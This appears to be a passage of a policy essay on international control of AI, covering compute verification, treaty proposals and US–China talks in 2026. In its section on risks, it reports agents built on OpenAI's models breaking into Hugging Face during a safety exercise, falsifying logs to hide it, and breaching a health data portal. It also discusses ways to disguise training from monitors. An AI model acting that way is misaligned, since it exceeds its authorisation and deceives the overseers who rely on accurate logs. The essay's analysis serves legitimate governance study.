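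Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by between 28 and 69 per cent. They trained the classifier on three of the disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught each of three disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the other, which updates only a small number of added weights and hides the updates among long stretches of inference, between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule that looked for the dip in power raised that figure to at least 98 per cent, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so a new disguise might still work.

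Few other inspection methods for AI have been tested against deliberate cheating. But Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models far smaller than the leading ones. They also did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Generating those attempts is inference, and it takes up much of the computation.

Even a 3 per cent error rate would be awkward in a large data centre. If the errors were spread evenly, about 300 of every 10,000 chips running only inference would be misclassified at any moment. Repeated measurements would correct random errors, but not a systematic one, such as a harmless kind of work that always looked like training.

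Chips can already report their own power use without a probe, but the owner's software reads the figures and could replace them with ones recorded during a harmless job.

#### Accounting for computation

Baker and colleagues describe another check that resembles the material balance at a plutonium plant. The developer declares every job it runs. Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They then add up the computation the declared jobs needed and compare the total with what the data centre could have done, judging by its power use. A gap may mean the developer ran something it did not declare.

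Suppose that a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. If the jobs achieve 40 per cent of this, the total is:

10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

If the inspectors' estimate is off by 5 per cent, they could miss about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which is more than the strictest proposed treaty limit of 10^24 for training a new model. Inspectors who account for plutonium have the same difficulty.

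*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The inspector's equipment would record the time and a hash of everything that passed through. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Inspectors could later require the operator to show that the declared jobs matched the recorded traffic. This would help them check a known data centre but not find a hidden one.

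#### Restricting what the chips can do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would allow an international body to slow the connections between chips. Training a large model normally requires many chips to exchange results constantly, while inference can run on small groups of chips. Slow connections would therefore hinder large-scale training much more than inference. But researchers are developing ways to train models over slow connections. If they succeed, this restriction would be less effective.

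A more ambitious idea is to build a meter into the chip. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip would contain 10,000 tiny circuits that count down an allowance of computation and need a new licence when it runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari rated how close 20 hardware methods were to use and found that those a treaty would need most, including meters of this kind, were the least developed. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to spread them widely enough. If the companies started at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2032 and 2034.

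The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about separate devices that governments could install in data centres. It concludes that rules on training and using AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues also see plausible ways to solve every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheats could get around both the chip-based methods and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Both assessments depend on work that governments would have to pay for before knowing whether they would have a treaty.

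### Inspecting the finished model

After training, a model no longer depends on the data centre that produced it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100 chips have enough memory to run it. Unlike a stolen atomic bomb, stolen weights can be copied, so a thief could run as many copies of the model as the available chips allowed.

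Inspectors could still check a model that its developer had declared. Baker and colleagues consider rules that would require a developer, before releasing a model widely, to test it for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would confirm that the test results were genuine and that the developer was running the model it had tested. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, but only by agreement with their developers.

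An inspector who checked the declared model could easily miss a copy elsewhere. The copy's new owner could also train it further, which takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. Scher and colleagues would therefore set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for this later training.

The tests may also miss a danger. Baker and colleagues caution that inspectors can confirm that a model scored below some limit without showing that the limit makes anyone safer. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows how much of a given ability makes a model dangerous.

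### Compute thresholds

Because dangerous abilities are hard to define, many proposals instead use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, the threshold for extra safety duties is 10^25 operations. Proposed bans on large training runs set the threshold anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range.

AI systems need less computation to reach a given ability as researchers find more efficient methods. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed an initial ban at 10^24 operations, which governments would have to review at least once a year because he expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time. But a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues put the ban at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

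If the computation needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, a threshold must fall by a factor of r^t over t years to keep covering the same ability. After three years, the threshold must be 3^3 = 27 times lower if r is 3, and 6^3 = 216 times lower if r is 6.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Over three years, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of between 6 and 150. The sixfold-a-year example is slightly above the study's range, but the study measured how well models predicted text, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities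 could fall at a different rate.

The next table shows what this would mean for inspectors. It starts with an ability that needs 10^26 operations and uses the earlier assumptions of 90 days of training at 40 per cent of an H100's top speed.

| Years from now | H100s needed if efficiency triples each year | H100s needed if efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
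| 2 | 3,600 | 890 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |

At the start, the data centre is large enough for satellites to find if nobody hides it. It drops below 10,000 chips, the size at which satellites may start to miss it, after about 13 months at the threefold rate and eight months at the sixfold rate. By the third year it looks like a hospital or a shipping container from the outside. It would also be too small for the checks Baker and colleagues designed, which are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

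The calculation leaves out two things that would make inspection even harder. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the building would shrink faster than the table shows. A developer willing to wait could also use half as many chips for twice as long.

Lowering the threshold every year would be politically difficult, because each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rule. There is also pressure to raise it. The compute behind leading models has been doubling about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 for this reason. That may be sensible for a law meant to cover only the most advanced models, but a treaty meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would have to lower its threshold.

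The compute threshold has the same weakness as denaturing in 1946, because both depend on a technical line between safe and dangerous work that later research can move. AI negotiators at least know that the line is moving, and they could write yearly reductions in the threshold into a treaty. But they would have to guess the rate, and a company might keep a more efficient training method secret, as the American government did with its improved bomb designs.

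If a violation needed fewer chips, the search for hidden data centres would fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten note that chip tracking and the monitoring of declared data centres would still work, because inspectors monitor each chip individually, although these methods would become more expensive. This makes it more important to register chips before their owners have a reason to hide them.

### What inspectors would learn

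Inspectors who could see everything inside a data centre could steal a developer's model weights and learn how it trains its models, what data it uses and what its customers ask. If the armed forces used the same data centre, the inspectors might also learn how they used it. Even a simple registry of chips would show a rival how much computing power a country had and where to attack it. AI inspection therefore involves the same trade-off between transparency and security as the search for hidden reactors.

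Even a power sensor meant to detect cheating might help a spy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models. Inspectors might reduce this risk by using a much less detailed sensor, since their classifier did almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one of every 256 measurements. Somebody would still have to test whether the remaining signal was safe to share.

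Most designs are meant to let inspectors answer their questions without receiving the underlying data. For example, if both sides keep only hashes of the weights and the traffic, they can later confirm that nobody has changed the originals. Inspectors who need to repeat part of a training run can do it on a small cluster that both sides guard, and take away only the result. The missile sensor of the 1980s worked on a similar principle.

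With these designs, each side would worry that the other had built a secret way into the monitoring devices, so both would have to examine the devices before installation. Ansari thinks perfect protection against a determined government is unrealistic, so the devices should reliably show any tampering, as nuclear seals do. Baker and colleagues also worry about devices that can shut chips down as well as monitor them, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

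The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* takes the opposite approach and would make all AI research public. Companies would then have fewer secrets for inspectors to steal. But everyone, including anyone with a hidden data centre, would also learn the most efficient training methods, so the threshold would have to fall faster.

Military data centres are the hardest case. Hashes and guarded clusters can keep a computer's work secret, but inspectors still have to know that the computer exists. A treaty that exempted military sites would let a government move forbidden training there, while one that included them would require the armed forces to show a rival where their computers were and how many chips they had.

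## Proposals for international control of AI

Most proposals for controlling AI internationally concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Nobody has built such a system, and the proposals differ on whether anyone should build one soon and, if so, who. Like the planners of 1946, anyone drafting such a proposal has to decide who runs the dangerous work, what to forbid, who checks compliance, in what order governments act, and what happens to a government that cheats.

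### A single international developer

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) discusses an "International Monopoly", the closest descendant of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. One international body would hold the resources needed to develop "transformative" AI, which the paper defines as AI that could rapidly and irreversibly change a whole area of economic or social life. Others could still write code and analyse data, as long as nobody could build a transformative system without the body.

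The consultants of 1946 wanted to control uranium from the mine onwards. Emery‑Xu and colleagues propose controlling the supply of advanced chips and tracking where they go. Any large data centre outside this system would then be a violation, whatever its owner used it for, just as a mine outside the Authority would have been.

But the same chips already run ordinary products. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that restricting access to chips would be difficult or impossible if national economies depended on them. Their warning is about a different scheme, but it applies here too. The international body would have to either take over the data centres behind chatbots and business software, or leave them in private hands and go back to checking how they were used.

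Emery‑Xu and colleagues also suggest that the body might need little policing if larger AI projects keep having an advantage, because potential rivals would see no hope of catching up. If the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, for example, even other great powers might fall too far behind. China would probably see this joint effort as an American lead under an international name. A head start would also not stop someone from using a fairly modest system to design a biological weapon, and Emery‑Xu and colleagues accept that this danger would still require worldwide inspection.

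To prevent misuse of the monopoly, the proposal would require digital "keys" from several major powers for large training runs. It also suggests putting the body's computers where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. The consultants proposed spreading the plants among countries to address the same problem.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues do not set out an order of steps, but they say that any plan relying on inspection has to explain what position the major powers would be in if the plan collapsed. The Baruch Plan of 1946 offered Moscow little reassurance on this point.

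### An inspection agency on nuclear lines

A less drastic idea is to leave development to companies and create an international agency to inspect their work. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, proposed such an agency, modeled on the IAEA. It would cover projects above some threshold of ability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, then individual governments would impose them, and the agency would come later.

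The nuclear comparison is awkward because the IAEA carries out its most demanding inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that great powers have never submitted to inspections as invasive as the IAEA's.

They also reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972, but the leading powers had nuclear weapons, which were more useful to them. The treaty did not provide for verification, and the Soviet Union violated it. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences the same year, when such systems barely worked, and the United States withdrew once the technology looked more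 promising. The limits on battleships between the world wars are perhaps the closest to a counterexample, but navies could build cruisers, submarines and aircraft instead.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues think the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent is non-proliferation. The leading powers would keep advanced AI, stop it from spreading, and agree on norms for using it. This would be less demanding for the great powers, since they could monitor goods crossing borders without opening their own laboratories to inspection. It would also divide the world into countries with the technology and countries without it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

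Non-proliferation, which would limit AI development to a few developers, might be enough if a somewhat better system eventually stops being worth a serious risk to them, as another warhead did for the superpowers. Otherwise, having fewer developers would only delay an accident.

### Treaties to ban superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on building superintelligence in a 2025 draft agreement that relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would stop training runs above the limits described in the discussion of inspection, track chips, and check how owners used them. People could go on using existing AI systems. If a government seemed about to break the ban, other members could act to stop it, using force as a last resort. The ban would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

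The draft would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The 1946 consultants rejected such a ban and proposed giving research on atomic explosives to the Authority. Scher and colleagues have reason to choose differently, because a more efficient training method reduces the number of chips a cheat needs. Even research by a trusted body could therefore weaken the inspections if it leaked.

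According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence". She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

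### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published Plan A in July 2026. Plan A is a scenario rather than a draft treaty, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The group chose to write a scenario because it thinks most AI policies prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project wants this openness so that governments can see what every developer is doing and enforce limits, and so that no small group controls the only superintelligent systems. It fears control by a small group almost as much as losing control to the systems themselves.

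Emery‑Xu and colleagues give a reason to worry about this part of the plan. They argue that limits on AI could keep many competitors close together, each within reach of a breakthrough and tempted to cheat or skip precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24 developers each have a 1 per cent chance of secretly breaking the rules in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is:

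1 − 0.99^240 ≈ 91 per cent

It is about 10 per cent for a single developer. The comparison is unfair to Plan A because open research should make each developer less likely to cheat successfully. If one did, the others would be close enough behind to limit its advantage, whereas a monopoly that broke its own rules would have no such rivals.

Plan A calls its penalty "mutually assured compute destruction", after "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War term for the superpowers' vulnerability to each other.

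### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang centred their proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang later joined Meta. They expect that if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals would begin with spying and covert interference, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They think the great powers are already in this situation, and want governments to make the threat clearer and more stable.

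This approach needs no treaty or international body. States would keep their own AI projects and monitor each other's, and they would separately prevent terrorists from getting chips and model weights.

Deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence because a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack but must sabotage a rival's AI project before it finishes. The saboteur must therefore know how close the rival is, which raises the problem of inspection again. Bombing a data centre also does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and it could leave outsiders knowing less than before, as the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites did.

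The proposal also resembles the ultimatums that some Americans wanted to send Moscow in the 1940s, but the threat would run in both directions, and covert sabotage is a much smaller step than an atomic attack. The last steps of escalation would still involve one nuclear power bombing another.

### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

*Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) announced a campaign named after the 1946 plan. Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, wants a new global organisation that would impose very strict bans and oversight and also share the benefits of AI. He focuses on how governments should write the treaty and leaves most of its terms to them.

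He blames "treaty-making as usual" for the failures of nuclear and climate talks since the Baruch Plan. He proposes a convention like the one that wrote the American constitution in 1787. It would have a fixed timetable and give powerful states extra weight. The 1787 delegates, however, could let their constitution take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, whereas an AI treaty without the United States or China would leave most of the danger unaddressed. The Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 could also decide by majority, but this did not help when the Soviet Union disagreed.

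Guerreschi wrote in 2025 that the world could not rely on China and the United States to define the treaty, but he later concentrated on those two governments. In a funding appeal, he wrote that it was "all in the hands of two men", Trump and Xi, and described a campaign to reach Trump through people Trump listens to. The coalition then had 10 member organisations and a budget of $7,500 a month.

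He also listed better-known non-members who had mentioned the Baruch Plan as a model, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who called it "an important avenue to explore".

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who runs the dangerous work | What is forbidden | Who checks | Order of steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American plan, 1946 | The Authority | National bombs and dangerous plants | The Authority | Survey first, American bombs last | Fixed by treaty, without a veto |
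| International Monopoly | One international body | Transformative AI built elsewhere | The body, mainly by tracking chips | Left open | Threat of a conventional strike |
| Inspection agency | Companies | Breaking safety rules above a threshold | International inspectors | Companies, then governments, then the agency | Limits on release |
| Non-proliferation | The leading powers | Spread to others | The leading powers | Can start with one state's export controls | Loss of access and other pressure |
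| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody | Large training runs and some research | The treaty's members and staff | Ban until development is safe | Pressure, then force |
| Plan A | Many companies in several countries | Secret research, and superintelligence before 2040 | Governments, helped by open research | US–China deal, then others catch up | Threat to destroy computing power |
| Threatened sabotage | Rival national projects | A bid for sole control | National intelligence | None | Sabotage, then air strikes |
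| Coalition for a Baruch Plan | A new global organisation | Superintelligence and grave misuse | The new organisation | Agree how to negotiate, then negotiate | Left to the negotiators |

Only some of these proposals draw on the 1946 plans. Emery‑Xu and colleagues take from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report the lesson that inspection cannot work while rival states do the dangerous work themselves. They also note that a ban on a whole class of activity is easier to police than a rule that requires inspectors to separate good uses from bad. Guerreschi draws a lesson about procedure. Plan A and the sabotage proposal draw on the later Cold War, when both superpowers had the bomb, and the OpenAI proposal draws on the IAEA.

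Boudreaux and colleagues, whose RAND study also stressed mutual vulnerability, argue that rivals will reject terms that lock in one state's lead. Molotov objected to the Baruch Plan on these grounds, and China could object in the same way to a treaty that froze AI development while American companies were ahead.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe the same difficulty from the leader's side. A state with a large lead will want a great deal in return for giving it up, and its rivals may have nothing that valuable to offer. They therefore think limits would be easiest to agree on before any state is far ahead. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, described an intermediate case in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives Beijing a reason to refuse a freeze, and Washington would also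 have something to lose from one.

### Whether the danger justifies it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), dispute the premise of most of these schemes. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They do not expect superintelligence to take control from people. They would rather make society more resilient, for example with better defences against cyberattacks, than restrict who may build AI. They think restrictions would be hard to enforce and would leave the technology with a few organisations, so that a failure at one of them could do more harm.

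At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be careful".

Two recent incidents are part of the evidence against this optimism. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. VOA adds that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents show that developers can lose control of existing systems, and that this does not depend on slow-moving organisations adopting them first. They do not show that superintelligence is near or uncontrollable. They make a good case for reporting incidents and securing tests, but a weaker one for a worldwide ban.

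Emery‑Xu and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, which concerns when to regulate a technology. Governments that regulate early may aim at the wrong risk, but by the time the risk is clear, the technology may have spread to people who are harder to regulate. This was less of a problem in 1946, because governments had already seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima.

A reasonable response is to start with measures that would be useful under several forecasts. A chip registry, for instance, does not commit anyone to a ban, and it becomes harder to create each year that chip sales go unrecorded. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that a registry makes it easier to introduce the restrictions they oppose.

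### Whether anyone could enforce it

People who accept the danger may still doubt that a treaty would hold. Inspectors could miss a hidden data centre, and more efficient training would make later ones smaller and harder to find. Emery‑Xu and colleagues fear that checks will become too unreliable if the necessary equipment and skills spread widely. If inspectors did catch the United States or China cheating, Acheson's objection would apply again, since no higher authority could punish either country.

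One reply is that a treaty can be useful without catching every violation, as long as it detects cheating early enough for others to respond before the balance of power changes. This reply is much stronger if cheating would take years and a large data centre than if it would take months and a building the size of a supermarket.

A ban is easier to enforce when breaking it would hurt the violator. In 1946 a secret bomb would have helped the government that built it. The AI Futures Project, however, does not expect people to keep effective control of superintelligent systems if the present race continues. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from secretly building one and would have its own reasons to obey a ban, so much of the enforcement problem would disappear.

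The difficulty is getting both governments to believe it. A leader who thinks his own engineers can control the system will still see an advantage in building it, and may suspect that warnings from abroad are meant to slow him down. Research on whether control is possible could therefore affect the prospects for a treaty as much as better inspection would. It could also make a treaty less likely, because a convincing method of control would make superintelligence safer to build and more tempting to build first.

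### Whether the authority would be a danger

An international body with the only superintelligent AI would be far more powerful than the Atomic Development Authority, which would mostly have run mines and power stations. Emery‑Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such a body might seize power, or that a group of states might take control of it and exclude the others. They expect poorer countries to be especially reluctant to trust richer ones with it. Guerreschi mentions people who would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that might end in authoritarian rule.

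Emery‑Xu and colleagues answer that the body might have no armed forces with which to dominate anyone, just as an international scientific agency in 1946 would have had no way to deliver a bomb. This comparison is not very reassuring, because an advanced AI system could attack through the internet, without anything like the aircraft a bomb needs, or influence the officials meant to supervise it.

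The proposal for shared keys is better. If the United States and China each had to approve every large training run, neither could use the body alone. But each key would be a veto, with the same defect as a veto inside the 1946 Authority. Either country could stop all the work, including safety work, to put pressure on the other over trade or Taiwan. The keys would also control only training, so somebody would still have to decide who could use the finished system and for what.

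Plan A avoids a single powerful body by keeping many developers, but this means more developers must be monitored. A ban avoids both problems while it lasts, but it requires inspectors with wide powers over the world's computers, which governments could also abuse. None of the schemes entirely removes the danger of concentrated power, and neither does letting companies race, since a single firm might win.

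### Companies and the White House in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate how fast they moved, and he wanted governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

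The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier" and urged the United States and China to start buying time at their September summit.

On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty, and it does not apply to Chinese companies.

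### The talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more happened until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

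At their summit in Washington in September, the leaders agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official statements, which are almost identical apart from the name of the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue".

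Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could use the channel, each would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. The channel also depends on each government answering when the other calls. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

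War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies these steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they include no limits, verification or enforcement. They most resemble the first stage of Vannevar Bush's plan of November 1945, but Washington and Beijing have announced no later stages like those Bush planned. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues for such limited cooperation, in which the two sides would share ways of handling specific risks without negotiating.

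Under the September statements, another exchange was due in November. By 11 November Bessent had said that the dialogue existed and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. News reports of the summit do not describe a separate session between officials, so it is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the promised exchange.

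Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, which he called very important, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA notes that neither side put the agreement in a written statement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would check. A promise about how armed forces use AI would also not limit how powerful the systems become.

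Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. But he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out every international body in the table above.

Meanwhile, on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as a safety measure will be slow to trade it away, and China has little reason to accept limits from a rival trying to stay ahead.

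Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the superpowers' system of nuclear treaties can be rebuilt in a world with three nuclear "peers", but finds more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons. The main example so far is the promise that humans will control nuclear launches.
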